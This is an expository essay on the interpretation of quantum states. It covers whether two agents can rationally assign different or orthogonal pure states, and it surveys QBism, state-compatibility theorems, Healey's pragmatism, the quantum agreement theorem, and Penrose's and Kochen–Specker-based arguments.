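The circuit proves that the outgoing state depends on the apparatus's initial state, but not that the initial state is a belief. Someone who holds that a pure state is a fact about a system can say that the apparatus really was in |0⟩, in which case Bob was wrong about the apparatus and therefore about the particle. Caves and colleagues recognize this, and say that anyone who holds the objective-preparations view must treat the apparatus's initial state as an objective fact. Their argument does rule out a compromise that many physicists find attractive, in which quantum states are only information and yet plain facts about laboratory equipment determine them.

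### From overlapping states to orthogonal ones

In the device example, Alice and Bob disagree completely about the apparatus before they disagree about the particle. DeBrota and Stacey and Fuchs both give an example with a milder beginning. It concerns two qubits, to which Alice assigns ρ₊ and Bob assigns ρ₋:

ρ₊ = ½(|0⟩⟨0| ⊗ |0⟩⟨0| + |+⟩⟨+| ⊗ |+⟩⟨+|)

ρ₋ = ½(|0⟩⟨0| ⊗ |0⟩⟨0| + |−⟩⟨−| ⊗ |−⟩⟨−|)

Suppose a source has two settings, which Alice and Bob consider equally likely. They agree that one setting produces two qubits in |0⟩, but Alice thinks the other produces two in |+⟩, and Bob thinks it produces two in |−⟩. The supports of the states they assign overlap, because both contain |00⟩, so the states are compatible by the usual criteria.

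The two agents now make a 0/1 measurement on the first qubit and leave the second alone. The setting they agree about always gives 0. The other setting gives 0 half the time, whichever agent is right about it. So both agents assign probability ¾ to 0 and ¼ to 1.

If the result is 0, Alice and Bob each raise the probability of the agreed setting from ½ to ⅔. Alice's state for the second qubit becomes ⅔|0⟩⟨0| + ⅓|+⟩⟨+|, and Bob's becomes ⅔|0⟩⟨0| + ⅓|−⟩⟨−|. Their states still differ, but not dramatically. If the result is 1, both must rule out the agreed setting, which was the only hypothesis they shared. Alice then assigns |+⟩ to the second qubit and Bob assigns |−⟩, and these states are orthogonal.

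| Stage | Alice's probability for + on the second qubit | Bob's probability for + on the second qubit |
|---|---|---|
| Before any measurement | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| After result 0 on the first qubit | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| After result 1 on the first qubit | 1 | 0 |

A simpler pair of states works in the same way. Replacing both |+⟩⟨+| and |−⟩⟨−| on the first qubit with |1⟩⟨1| makes that qubit a label for the setting. Result 1 then has probability ½, and after it Alice still assigns |+⟩ and Bob still assigns |−⟩.

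The same split can arise without quantum mechanics. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that the first of two boxes contains a white ball, but Alice is sure the second contains a red ball and Bob is sure it contains a blue one. Somebody picks a box at random. When Alice and Bob learn that it is the second, Alice becomes certain that the ball is red and Bob that it is blue. Ordinary probability theory allows this, and DeBrota and Stacey use the quantum version to argue that quantum mechanics makes probabilities no more objective than they were before. They also take it as an extreme case of the general point that evidence need not remove the differences between people's priors.

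But the second box contains a ball, and the ball has a colour, so either Alice or Bob is mistaken. QBists hold that nothing in the second qubit corresponds to the ball's colour. The example shows that two agents who start with compatible states can reason correctly from one result and end up with orthogonal states, but it does not establish the QBист claim.

### Neither right nor wrong

Suppose Alice and Bob have got result 1 and are about to make a +/− measurement on the second qubit. In principle, Alice would stake her life on + and Bob would stake his on −. Fuchs says that neither is right or wrong before the measurement, and that neither will be afterwards "unless one equates right and wrong with living and dying". In his view, if each agent had a coherent set of beliefs leading up to the first assignment, each has done everything that could be asked in a "genuinely indeterministic world".

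Suppose the result is +. Bob has lost his bet and has to decide what to believe after a result he held to be impossible. A QBist can agree that he was wrong in the everyday sense that the proposition "The result will be −" turned out to be false. But a QBist denies that anything in the world made + the correct result to expect before the measurement.

Caves and colleagues support this with the philosopher Alan White's distinction between a person being certain and a thing being certain. "He is certain that it will rain" does not imply "it is certain that it will rain", and the second does not imply the first. Two people can be certain of opposite outcomes, though an outcome cannot be both certain and not certain. For QBists, only a person's certainty exists in quantum mechanics. Alice's certainty was a fact about her, and if nothing settled the result in advance, she was lucky to bet on +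 but no more correct than Bob.

How convincing Fuchs's answer is depends on whether one accepts the indeterminism behind it. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.3 has not necessarily made an error, but one who gave it 0 seems to have made one, unless there was nothing for him to get right. Someone who thinks that the second qubit already had the property + will say that Alice's state described it and Bob's did not. Fuchs's answer follows from the QBist view of the world, so it cannot serve as evidence for that view.

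Fuchs and Stacey suspect that people resist the answer partly because they picture assigning a pure state as a way to control the system's inner workings. In their view, a pure state only gathers up what the agent already believes. In their example, an agent treats another person as a quantum system. She starts with many beliefs about him, including that he is her friend, and refines them until, perhaps, she arrives at a pure state. That state includes her belief in the friendship and does not replace it. On this account, Alice and Bob could refine their beliefs with equal care and arrive at orthogonal pure states, because they started from different beliefs.

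Agents may also assign different pure states because they are in different places. *Quantum Bayesianism* (2008), a study by the philosopher Christopher Timpson, applies the view to Wigner's friend. The friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory and assigns it a pure state that matches her result. Wigner, outside, assigns an entangled state to the laboratory and its contents. On the Quantum Bayesian view, Timpson writes, "neither is right and neither is wrong", because there is no fact about which state a thing should have.

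Caves, Fuchs and Schack call an agent's belief that some result is impossible a firm belief. *Objective probability and quantum fuzziness* (2007) includes the objection against them that if two agents assign different pure states, no density operator can respect the firm beliefs of both. In the example at the start of this section, Alice holds that 1 is impossible and Bob holds that 0 is, and no state can give both results probability zero. QBists accept the calculation, but they do not think that anyone has to combine Alice's beliefs with Bob's. The objection therefore works only if there is a reason why two people's beliefs about one system should be compatible.

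### How the authors changed their minds

*Quantum probabilities as Bayesian probabilities* (Caves, Fuchs and Schack, 2001) already treated quantum states as states of knowledge. It gave equal standing to the states that people with different partial information assign, such as the parties to a quantum cryptography protocol and an eavesdropper. But it also claimed that maximal information, meaning as much as anyone could know about a system, dictates a single pure state. Caves, Fuchs and Schack later withdrew that claim.

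Suppose Alice is certain that the 0/1 measurement will give 0, but she prices a ticket that pays a dollar on 0 at only 90 cents. She is then willing to sell the ticket for 90 cents, even though she is certain she will have to pay the buyer a dollar and lose 10 cents. Coherence requires her to raise the price to a dollar. The only density operator that gives 0 a probability of 1 is |0⟩⟨0|, so she must assign |0⟩. This state leaves her uncertain about every complete measurement that does not include |0⟩ among its results, so nobody could be certain about more measurements than she is.

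QBists can still accept each of these steps. But Bob, who is certain of 1, can use the same argument to show that he must assign |1⟩. To exclude Bob, one has to assume that maximal information means knowing the true answer, not just feeling certain of one. The authors did describe maximal information in terms of "knowing the answer" to as many questions as possible. According to Stacey, the unexamined premise is that a prediction with probability 1 amounts to a physical truth that does not depend on any agent.

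They had used the claim to argue that quantum mechanics connects probability with frequency more tightly than classical physics can. If a scientist has the same maximal information about each of many particles, they reasoned, she must assign the same pure state |ψ⟩ to all of them. Her probability that the observed frequencies will lie close to the Born rule's values then approaches 1 as the number of particles grows. In classical physics, only complete knowledge could guarantee that all the trials were the same, and complete knowledge leaves nothing to chance. Stacey says that a QBist needs no such guarantee. If the probabilities are hers, she is free to treat the trials as identical and to change her mind later.

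Their paper is dated 23 September 2001, when Fuchs was already moving away from its position. In October he wrote that he had gone through "a phase transition". Despite his Bayesian talk, he had not realized how much followed from taking probabilities to be degrees of belief. In July 2002 he gathered his letters on the subject into a collection, which he summarizes on a Perimeter Institute page. He first took a quantum state to be information or knowledge, then a freely chosen degree of belief, and finally only the bets an agent is prepared to endorse at a given moment. He expected critics to call this last view a reductio ad absurdum of the whole approach, but he regarded it as "a godsend" because it at once ruled out so many parts of the theory as candidates for reality.

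Fuchs recalls having to fight "tooth and nail" with Caves, Schack and Mermin, who were all reluctant to go so far. The reason for going further was consistency. A Bayesian who follows de Finetti cannot allow facts to determine probabilities, and if facts could determine a pure state, they would also determine every probability it contains, including the probabilities of ½ that |0⟩ gives for + and −.

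The change is visible in *Conditions for compatibility of quantum state assignments* (2002), which derives a condition for compatible states entirely from the beliefs of the people involved and calls this preferable, for a Bayesian, to a derivation that appeals to a real state of affairs. The change was complete by 2007, when the three authors wrote that two scientists who obey all the rules of quantum mechanics can in principle assign different pure states to one system "without either of them being wrong".

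Stacey does not count even this as QBism, because the 2007 paper still refers to two agents who start from the same facts with different priors, which suggests that they share those facts. For a QBist, results are personal, so the proper comparison is between two sets of beliefs that a single agent might bring to her own data. DeBrota and Stacey present the two-qubit example this way, with one agent who could have started from either ρ₊ or ρ₋. Their version does not need a shared result, but it no longer describes a disagreement between two people.

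## The case that shared information limits disagreement

Many physicists agree with QBists that a quantum state does not describe a particle, but they think it expresses what somebody knows about the particle rather than what somebody believes. Nobody can know something false, so two people cannot know contradictory things, although they can believe them. If Alice knows that the 0/1 measurement will give 0, Bob cannot know that it will give 1. On this view, people with different information may assign different states to the same particle, but only within limits.

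### Peierls's two conditions

The physicist Rudolf Peierls tried to state those limits in 1991. He held that a density operator represents our knowledge of a system. People's density operators may differ because one person measured more accurately than another, or saw only part of someone else's results. Peierls required that the density operators commute, meaning that multiplying them in either order gives the same answer, and that their product not be zero.

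He based the commuting condition on the uncertainty principle. If Alice knows what the 0/1 measurement will give, Bob cannot know what the +/− measurement will give, because learning this would have required a measurement that destroyed Alice's knowledge. He required a non-zero product so that "the two observers should not contradict each other". The product of two pure states is zero only when they are orthogonal, so this condition excludes |0⟩ with |1⟩ but allows |0⟩ with |+⟩.

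Fuchs pointed out to Mermin that the commuting condition is too strict, and a simple source shows why. Suppose that it has three equally likely settings, which produce |0⟩, |+⟩ and |−⟩. The operator chooses |0⟩, then tells Alice truthfully that she did not choose |−⟩ and tells Bob truthfully that she did not choose |+⟩. They assign

ρ_A = ½(|0⟩⟨0| + |+⟩⟨+|)

ρ_B = ½(|0⟩⟨0| + |−⟩⟨−|)

These operators do not commute, yet Alice and Bob have both reasoned correctly from true information. If they share their information, they will agree on |0⟩.

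### The theorem of Brun, Finkelstein and Mermin

Brun, Finkelstein and Mermin replaced both of Peierls's conditions with a single one a decade later, in *How much state assignments can differ*. They call density operators compatible if they could represent what different people know about the same system. They prove that density operators on a finite-dimensional system are compatible if and only if their supports share at least one state.

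One half of the proof shows that compatible states must share a vector. Suppose that each person's state is based on part of a sound body of information, all of which one person, Zeno, could in principle possess. If anyone's information rules out a result, that result will not occur, so Zeno's density operator must give it probability zero. A density operator gives a vector probability zero only if it maps that vector to zero. It then also maps every superposition of such vectors to zero, so the superpositions are impossible results too. The vectors that anyone rules out, together with all their superpositions, cannot fill the whole space, because a measurement must have some result. At least one vector is therefore perpendicular to all of them, and that vector lies in every person's support.

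The other half shows that sharing a vector is enough, by constructing circumstances in which the states would arise. It starts from the fact that any vector in the support of a density operator can appear in some mixture that yields the operator. For example,

0.999|0⟩⟨0| + 0.001|1⟩⟨1| = 0.998|0⟩⟨0| + 0.001|+⟩⟨+| + 0.001|−⟩⟨−|

so a physicist who never thought about |+⟩ has in effect given it a weight of one in a thousand. The weight available is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, which is why the proof needs a finite number of dimensions. With infinitely many, there may be no smallest one.

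Alice's ρ_A and Bob's ρ_B share |0⟩. To produce them, take three qubits in the joint state

(|0⟩|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩|+⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩|−⟩)/√3

Alice holds the first qubit, Bob holds the second, and nobody touches the third. Alice makes a 0/1 measurement on her qubit and gets 0, which eliminates the last term. She doesn't know Bob's result, or even whether he has measured anything, so she assigns the third qubit ρ_A, an equal mixture of |0⟩ and |+⟩. If Bob also gets 0, he assigns ρ_B by the same reasoning. Both get 0 with probability ⅓, and anyone who knew both results would assign |0⟩. The same construction works for other weights if the coefficients are changed, and for more people if qubits are added.

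The support of a pure state contains only multiples of one vector, so two pure states are compatible only if they are identical. This excludes |0⟩ with |+⟩ as well as |0⟩ with |1⟩. If Alice assigns |0⟩ and Bob assigns |+⟩, Alice rules out the result 1 and Bob rules out −. Since |1⟩ and |−⟩ span the whole space, together they have ruled out every state. Peierls reached the same conclusion by considering how a measurement disturbs a particle. Brun and colleagues need no assumption about how Alice and Bob acquired their knowledge, as long as nothing has since made it obsolete.

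The two-qubit example is not a counterexample to the theorem. In that example, Alice and Bob started from the compatible states ρ₊ and ρ₋, and a single result 1 led them to |+⟩ and |−⟩. The supports of ρ₊ and ρ₋ share only |00⟩. If both states rested on sound information, anyone who combined that information would assign |00⟩ and consider the result 1 impossible. So if the result is 1, Alice or Bob, or both, relied on unsound information.

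### What the theorem takes for granted

Brun and colleagues say that the theorem does not apply to guesses, to conclusions from badly designed measurements, or to information that later measurements have overtaken. This weakens the theorem as an argument against QBism, because QBists hold that every state assignment includes a judgment that no measurement supplied. In *Compatibility of state assignments and pooling of information* (2013), Brun, Hsieh and Perry concede that most discussions of compatibility, including their own, implicitly assume that the observers began with the same or very similar priors and a strong base of shared knowledge. They add that nothing obliges observers to start from the same prior, although scientists often reach a consensus by sharing large amounts of data.

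The other limit is that perhaps nobody can ever know that a result is strictly impossible. The support of every realistic state would then be the whole space, and all such states would be compatible. Brun and colleagues answer that quantum mechanics does forbid some results outright under ideal conditions, and they find it significant how much follows from impossible results alone. Still, the theorem allows some extreme disagreements. If Alice assigns |0⟩ and Bob assigns 0.001|0⟩⟨0| + 0.999|1⟩⟨1|, their states are compatible, although he is nearly certain of the result she excludes.

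In *Compatibility of quantum states*, Poulin and Blume-Kohout therefore proposed a score from 0 to 1 for how similar the weights can be when two people write their density operators as mixtures of the same states. When one person's state is pure, the score is the square root of the largest weight that state can have in the other person's mixture. Alice and Bob score about 0.03 in this example, and would score more than 0.999 if Bob's weights were reversed. Poulin and Blume-Kohout argue that a low score between two people who got their information by measurement suggests that they received different systems, that their equipment is miscalibrated, or that something very improbable has happened.

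But Brun, Hsieh and Perry argue that no scale can be derived from the states alone, because a state does not record all the information behind it. Suppose somebody guarantees Alice that the average score on the +/− measurement is 0.5, and guarantees Bob that it is −0.5. If each then assigns the state that assumes as little else as possible, their states are compatible even though the guarantees contradict each other.

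### The same condition from beliefs alone

QBists can accept the theorem's mathematics and still deny that people whose states fail the condition have made a mistake. Caves, Fuchs and Schack took a step toward this view in *Conditions for compatibility of quantum state assignments*. They objected to the assumption that no measurement can give a result that anyone's state rules out, because it treats one person's certainty as a guarantee about the world. Their own derivation of the condition uses only people's firm beliefs about which results are impossible.

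The argument requires a stricter form of coherence. Suppose Alice thinks that the result 1 is possible but gives it probability zero. She would then pay a dollar for a ticket that returns a dollar if the result is 0. She is coherent, since she is not certain to lose, but she could lose her dollar and has no chance of a profit. Strong coherence forbids such bets, so an agent gives probability zero only to results that she believes impossible. Several people's states are compatible if some density operator gives probability zero to every result that any of them firmly believes impossible. Such an operator exists exactly when the supports of their states share a nonzero vector.

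They illustrate the idea with a die, on which opposite faces add up to 7. Alice sees 4 dots on the north face, so she knows that the top shows neither 4 nor 3. Bob sees 1 dot on the east face, so he excludes 1 and 6. Their beliefs are compatible, because both allow 2 and 5. Then Carol, from across the room, says that the south face shows 5, which excludes exactly those two numbers. To agree, at least one of the three must give up a firm belief. Perhaps Carol misread the die, or perhaps somebody tossed it after Alice and Bob had looked. Nobody can tell from the contradiction alone who should change their mind.

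### Four criteria and two disagreements

Caves, Fuchs and Schack also compared this condition with criteria that depend on what a measurement could reveal. These criteria assume that everyone describes the measurement in the same way. The table applies these criteria to two disagreements. Alice assigns |0⟩ in both, while Bob assigns |+⟩ in the first and |1⟩ in the second.

| Criterion | Alice certain of 0, Bob certain of + | Alice certain of 0, Bob certain of 1 |
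|---|---|---|
| Equal support: for every measurement, all agree on which results are possible | Fails. In the 0/1 measurement, Alice excludes 1 and Bob gives it ½ | Fails. In the 0/1 measurement, each excludes the result the other expects |
| Shared vector: the supports have a vector in common | Fails, though no single measurement shows it | Fails. The 0/1 measurement must contradict one of them |
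| Post-Peierls: every measurement has a result that all think possible | Met. In the 0/1 measurement, for example, both allow 0 | Fails. In the 0/1 measurement, neither result is possible for both |
| Weak: for at least one measurement, all agree on which results are possible | Met. Halfway between the two axes, both give 0.85 and 0.15 | Met. In the +/− measurement, both give even odds |

The post-Peierls criterion extends Peierls's requirement of a non-zero product to any number of people. Alice and Bob, who assign |0⟩ and |+⟩, meet it because two states can fail it only if they are orthogonal. If every result of a measurement ruled out one of their states, the measurement would distinguish the two with certainty, which is impossible for states that overlap.

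Classical physics has only one complete measurement, so the weak criterion is as strict as equal support, and the post-Peierls and shared-vector criteria coincide. Quantum mechanics has many, which makes the weak criterion the loosest of all. Caves, Fuchs and Schack prove that any finite set of states meets it. For |0⟩ and |1⟩, Alice and Bob can make the +/− measurement, since both consider either result possible. If the result is +, both will then assign |+⟩. Caves, Fuchs and Schack therefore call the shared-vector condition "neither sufficient nor necessary".

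This variety of criteria gives the QBist case only limited support. Whether |0⟩ and |+⟩ are compatible depends on the criterion, but |0⟩ and |1⟩ fail every criterion except the one that all pairs of states meet. The QBist defence of orthogonal assignments therefore has to rest on the claim that two people's states can contradict each other without either person being wrong.

### Agreement about the particle before the measurement

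Leifer and Spekkens (2011), in *A Bayesian approach to compatibility, improvement, and pooling of quantum states*, argue that the weak criterion is not about compatibility. Suppose somebody tosses a coin and hides it. Alice is sure it landed heads, and Bob is sure it landed tails. If somebody then tosses it again and shows them the result, they will agree about the second toss but still disagree about the first. In the same way, Leifer and Spekkens say, a +/− measurement disturbs the particle, so agreement afterwards does not resolve the original dispute.

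They therefore keep separate states for the particle before and after the measurement. When an agent gets a result with operator E, she updates her state for the particle as it was before by a quantum version of Bayes's rule:

ρ → √ρ E √ρ / tr(ρE)

If ρ is |0⟩⟨0|, the right-hand side is |0⟩⟨0| again for every result that Alice thinks possible. Bob's |1⟩⟨1| doesn't change either. No data can reconcile Alice and Bob about the particle before the measurement, just as no data can raise a prior of exactly zero.

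A QBist can give the same answer as for the coloured balls in the two boxes, that nothing in the particle before the measurement corresponds to heads or tails. A state is also a guide to future bets, and after the measurement nobody can bet on the particle as it was before. But then the measurement has only made the disagreement irrelevant, so it is not evidence that the two states were compatible.

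Leifer and Spekkens also derive the shared-vector condition in two ways, one for each of the two main kinds of Bayesian. Objective Bayesians hold that everyone starts from the same prior state and differs only in the data they have seen. New data can remove vectors from a support but never add any. A person who had seen both Alice's data and Bob's would therefore assign a state whose support lies within both Alice's and Bob's, so those two supports must overlap.

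Subjective Bayesians cannot use this argument, because they do not require a common prior. Leifer and Spekkens instead ask whether there is an experiment that Alice and Bob would describe in the same way, with a possible result after which they would assign the same state. Such an experiment exists exactly when the supports of their current states share a nonzero vector. For ρ_A and ρ_B, a 0/1 measurement works, because Alice and Bob would assign the same state after the result 0.

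They agree with Caves, Fuchs and Schack that it is not irrational for two agents to assign orthogonal pure states. In their view, Alice and Bob can use the condition to judge whether it is worth collecting more data, or whether one of them must first revise his or her beliefs wholesale. QBists can accept this use of the condition, but it no longer shows that anyone is mistaken.

### Mohrhoff's objection to "legitimately"

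Ulrich Mohrhoff accepts more of the QBist case than most of its critics. In *Objective probability and quantum fuzziness*, he agrees that nothing in a particle guarantees the result of a measurement, even when that result is certain, and that quantum states have no objective status. But he rejects the claim that two agents might "legitimately" assign different pure states. If quantum states are only beliefs, he remarks, of course they can be inconsistent, as one person's beliefs often are. But two conflicting beliefs don't both become legitimate just because nature does not forbid them.

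For Mohrhoff, a quantum state is an algorithm for calculating the probabilities of measurement results from the results of actual measurements. Suppose a magnet and a filter let through only atoms that swerve up. To predict how these atoms will behave at a second magnet, a physicist needs only the angle between the two magnets and the rules of quantum mechanics. Prior beliefs do not enter the calculation, so everyone who starts from the same results should get the same probabilities.

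This conflicts with the argument from the preparation device, in which the outgoing state depends on the device's own initial state. Mohrhoff replies that a device whose output depends on its initial state is not a legitimate preparation device. But this definition does not show how to recognize a legitimate one. An experimenter who treats a magnet as a reliable filter has already judged that it meets the definition, and QBists claim that such judgments always draw on prior beliefs. Mohrhoff has a good case that people who accept the same results and the same description of the equipment should assign the same state, but he has not shown that the facts alone compel anyone to accept that description.

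### Healey's view: correct for a situation

The philosopher Richard Healey argues that different quantum states can be correct at the same time without being personal. Like the QBists, he denies that a quantum state describes a system or that the state's change after a measurement is a physical process. But in *Quantum States as Objective Informational Bridges* (2016) he argues that only expectations based on correct states are generally reliable. On his view, a state connects what someone in a given physical situation can find out with what she cannot, and it is correct only if it would be correct for anyone in that situation.

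In the earlier example of the entangled pair (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, Alice measures her qubit and gets 0, while Bob, far away, has not measured his and has heard nothing. On Healey's view, the correct state for Bob's qubit is |0⟩ relative to Alice's situation and ½|0⟩⟨0| + ½|1⟩⟨1| relative to Bob's. Alice and Bob can both be right, but someone in Alice's situation who assigned |1⟩ would be wrong. The supports of the two correct states share the vector |0⟩, and *Quantum decoherence in a pragmatist view* (2012) cites a theorem by Brun and colleagues that limits how much such states can differ.

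Healey's position avoids the QBist argument that a correct state would have to change instantly at a distance, because the correct state relative to Bob's situation changes only when Bob can learn Alice's result, not when she measures. *Quantum Measurement without Ontology* (2026) emphasizes that a state is relative to a physical situation, not to an agent. The situation need not contain anybody, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Healey holds that there would be quantum states and Born probabilities even in a world without agents. QBists cannot say this, since they define a state by somebody's beliefs.

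Healey's account depends on what makes a state correct for a situation. He points to physical conditions that back the assignment, and to the statistics of objective events, which a correct state helps to predict. He allows that physicists may have good evidence for the backing conditions without being able to specify them exactly. The philosopher Lina Jansson objects that this puts crucial information about the state's physical ground in a black box. QBists can raise a related objection. Alice's situation supports |0⟩ only if the source really produced the entangled pair and her device really performed a 0/1 measurement, and QBists regard both as her judgments. Healey would answer that statistics can show such judgments to be mistaken, but whether they can depends on what an agent can learn from repeated trials.

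### The agreement theorem

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that Bayesians with a common prior cannot agree to disagree. Suppose that Alice and Bob start with the same probabilities and then see different evidence. Their new probabilities for an event must be equal if those probabilities are common certainty, which means that each is certain what the other's probability is, each is certain that the other is certain, and so on without end.

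García Díaz, Brandenburger and Scarpa (2026) proved a quantum version in *The Quantum Agreement Theorem*. Alice and Bob assign the same initial state to three systems, one in Alice's laboratory, one in Bob's and one that neither can reach. Each measures the system in their own laboratory and updates by the standard rule. If their measurements commute with each other and with the property they are estimating, so that the order of measurement makes no difference, then common certainty of their probabilities again implies that they agree.

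If Alice's measurement does not commute with the property, she and Bob can disagree. In one example, the initial state is an equal superposition of two branches, and the property concerns Alice's system and the unreachable system together. Alice's measurement distinguishes the branches, but Bob's does not. After seeing her result, Alice is left with a single branch and assigns the property a probability of ⅓, while Bob keeps the superposition and assigns ⅔. Both probabilities are common certainty. If a classical record stores the results, the superposition disappears and both assign ⅓. The disagreement also requires Bob to be uncertain whether Alice has measured. If he were certain that she had, he would assign ⅓ even without knowing her result.

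Another theorem in the same paper seems to apply directly to the dispute about |0⟩ and |1⟩. Whatever the initial state, and even if the measurements do not commute, Alice cannot get a result that makes her certain of a property and also certain that Bob is certain of its negation. García Díaz and colleagues still think their results as a whole support interpretations such as QBism, because quantum mechanics allows milder disagreements.

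All three theorems assume that Alice and Bob share an initial state, which a QBist need not accept. A shared prior is often a reasonable idealization in a laboratory where everyone has the same training, but Leifer and Spekkens call it the exception rather than the rule for subjective Bayesians. A QBist can still use such a theorem in her own reasoning. If Alice believes that Bob shares her initial state and updates as she does, she should not expect to become certain of 0 while also being certain that he is certain of 1. This constrains her beliefs about Bob but does not oblige him to share her state.

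García Díaz and colleagues also bound the disagreement when Alice and Bob start from different states. If the measurements and the property commute, the gap between their probabilities is at most twice the distance between their initial states, divided by a number no greater than 1. This distance is the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues of the difference between the two density operators. When noise has slightly altered one copy of a shared state, the distance is small and the bound is useful. Between orthogonal states the distance is 2, so the bound is at least 4, which is uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

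## The case that a pure state is a fact about the system

Other physicists and philosophers think the correct state depends on the particle, not on anyone's information about it. Their best evidence is that some measurement outcomes are certain. A probability of ½ may reflect only ignorance, but when a particle in |0⟩ gives 0 every time, it is natural to think the measurement found something that was already there.

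### The argument from certainty

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose gave the argument in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*, in a passage that Caves and colleagues quote. For any pure state |χ⟩, there is a yes/no measurement in which |χ⟩⟨χ| is the operator for yes. A system in |χ⟩ is certain to give yes, and a system in any other pure state gives yes with a lower probability. When |χ⟩ is |0⟩, a state that points one degree away gives yes with a probability about one part in 13,000 below 1. Penrose concluded that state vectors "must be objectively real".

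A physicist has to know |χ⟩ to choose this measurement, so she cannot use it to discover an unknown state. But Penrose argues that whatever state a particle is in, one measurement on it has a result that is certain, whether or not anyone knows which measurement that is.

Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen had turned a similar idea into a principle in 1935. According to their reality criterion, if someone can predict the value of a physical quantity with certainty, without disturbing the system, then something in reality corresponds to that quantity. Their argument can be illustrated with two qubits, one held by Alice and one by Bob, in the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Alice can predict Bob's 0/1 result from her own. The same state equals (|++⟩ + |−−⟩)/√2, so she can predict his +/− result by making the +/− measurement instead. Neither measurement touches Bob's qubit, so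 by the criterion its 0/1 value and its +/− value were both real all along. No quantum state makes both certain, so Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen concluded that quantum states leave something out.

Penrose wanted to show that quantum states are real, and Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen wanted to show that they are incomplete, but both arguments infer a feature of the system from a prediction that cannot fail. QBists reject that inference because they treat even a probability of 1 as a personal degree of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they allow that if Alice assigns probability 1 to an outcome, another rational agent who is equally well informed might be less sure.

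### If facts fix the state

Penrose's argument begs the question against QBists, because it starts from a particle that is in some state, and QBists deny that particles are in states at all. But Caves and colleagues think it refutes the compromise view that a quantum state is only information and yet the facts about a preparation device determine it. If those facts determine the state |0⟩, they also guarantee that the 0/1 measurement will give 0, whatever anyone believes. Caves and colleagues call it "simply inconsistent" to accept such a guarantee while denying that the state is part of physical reality.

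Mermin, who had not yet become a QBist, objected in private correspondence that an objective property need not belong to any object or have a location. On his view, the state of Bob's qubit after Alice's measurement could be objective without being a property of the qubit alone. Caves and colleagues reply that if the result of a measurement on Bob's qubit is objectively certain, and distant events cannot affect it, it is hard to see where the property could be except in the qubit.

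Friederich (2012), in *In defence of non-ontic accounts of quantum states*, draws on Healey to offer a different solution, close to Healey's own. He defines a correct state assignment as one that follows from the rules of quantum mechanics and what the agent is in a position to know. The facts therefore settle which state each person should assign, although there is no single state that the particle is in. This does not fully answer Caves and colleagues, who were asking about the result. If Alice is right to be certain of 0, and Bob in her place would be wrong to be certain of 1, something must make her right.

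QBists avoid the difficulty by denying that facts alone ever determine |0⟩. For them, "the result is certain to be 0" therefore expresses one agent's conviction and is not a true or false statement about the particle.

Caves and colleagues consider an obvious objection. A scientist is certain that a long series of 0/1 measurements on one qubit will give 0 every time, and it does. The critic suggests that the unbroken run should surprise him and that it needs an explanation independent of his beliefs. Caves and colleagues answer that only a 1 would have surprised him, because he had already taken account of his experience, the earlier results and his knowledge of physics, so nothing could make him more certain. This is a good answer about the scientist's expectations, but the critic wanted to know why the qubit kept giving 0. To that, they reply that there is no underlying mechanism to find,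 which they regard as perhaps the most important lesson of quantum mechanics.

Friederich objects to the QBist escape because it also makes it a matter of personal judgment which measurement a device performs. He argues that physicists almost always agree about what their devices measure, and that it is hard to see how quantum mechanics could be so successful if they did not. He adds that if there were no fact about which quantity an experimenter had measured, nobody could learn a quantity's value by experiment. QBists can easily accept that physicists agree about measurements, just as they accept that physicists agree about preparation devices. The objection about knowledge is more serious, because a physicist who reports a particle's spin seems to be claiming more than that she had a certain experience.

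### The argument from locality

Caves and colleagues also give a positive argument that nothing in the world guarantees a result predicted with certainty. They adapted it from one the philosopher Allen Stairs published in 1983. It combines an entangled pair with a theorem that Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in the 1960s.

The theorem applies only to systems with at least three dimensions. Each pure state of a qubit belongs to only one complete measurement, but in three dimensions the same state can belong to many. The state (0, 0, 1), for instance, can be a result of a measurement whose other results are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), or of one whose other results are (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. If the system already has a yes or no answer for every state, each complete measurement must contain exactly one yes, so a yes for (0, 0, 1) means a no for the other four. Kochen and Specker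 proved that no assignment of answers can satisfy this rule for all measurements at once. Caves and colleagues use a later proof by Asher Peres that starts from 33 states. Filling in the missing members of each measurement gives 57 states in 40 measurements, and every assignment of yes and no breaks the rule in at least one of them.

The theorem alone does not rule out pre-existing answers. The answer for (0, 0, 1) might depend on which two other results the experimenter measures alongside it. The entangled pair blocks this escape. Alice and Bob, far apart, each hold one particle from a pair in the state

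(|00⟩ + |11⟩ + |22⟩)/√3

Alice chooses one of the 40 measurements and makes it on her particle. The components of Peres's states are all real numbers, so whichever state she finds, she assigns the same one to Bob's particle. A yes/no measurement for that state on Bob's particle is now certain to give yes, and the ones for the other two states in her measurement are certain to give no. If certainty requires a guarantor, something in the world guarantees all three answers. If the guarantor cannot depend on what Alice does far away, it must have been there whichever of the 40 measurements she chose. There must then be guaranteed answers for all 57 states, with exactly one yes in each measurement, which is impossible by Kochen and Specker's theorem.

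The argument depends on several premises besides the quantum predictions for the pair:

- A result with probability 1 has a guarantor outside the agent.
- The guarantor is local, so that nothing Alice does affects the situation around Bob's particle before light could get there.
- Alice's measurement has a single result.
- One may put together conclusions about measurements that Alice could have made but did not.

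Caves and colleagues give up the first premise. Someone who thinks a pure state is a fact about the system would rather give up another. In the pilot-wave theory, where a real wave guides particles that always have positions, events in one place can instantly affect particles in another. Supporters of many worlds deny that Alice gets only one result. Caves and colleagues recognize that an objective state for Bob's particle leads in one of these directions, and they find both unattractive. But many realists already accept nonlocality because Bell's theorem rules out a broad class of local explanations for the correlations between entangled particles, so the locality argument gives them no new reason to worry. As for the last premise, Friederich notes that Stairs himself later argued against drawing such conclusions about unperformed measurements from entangled pairs.

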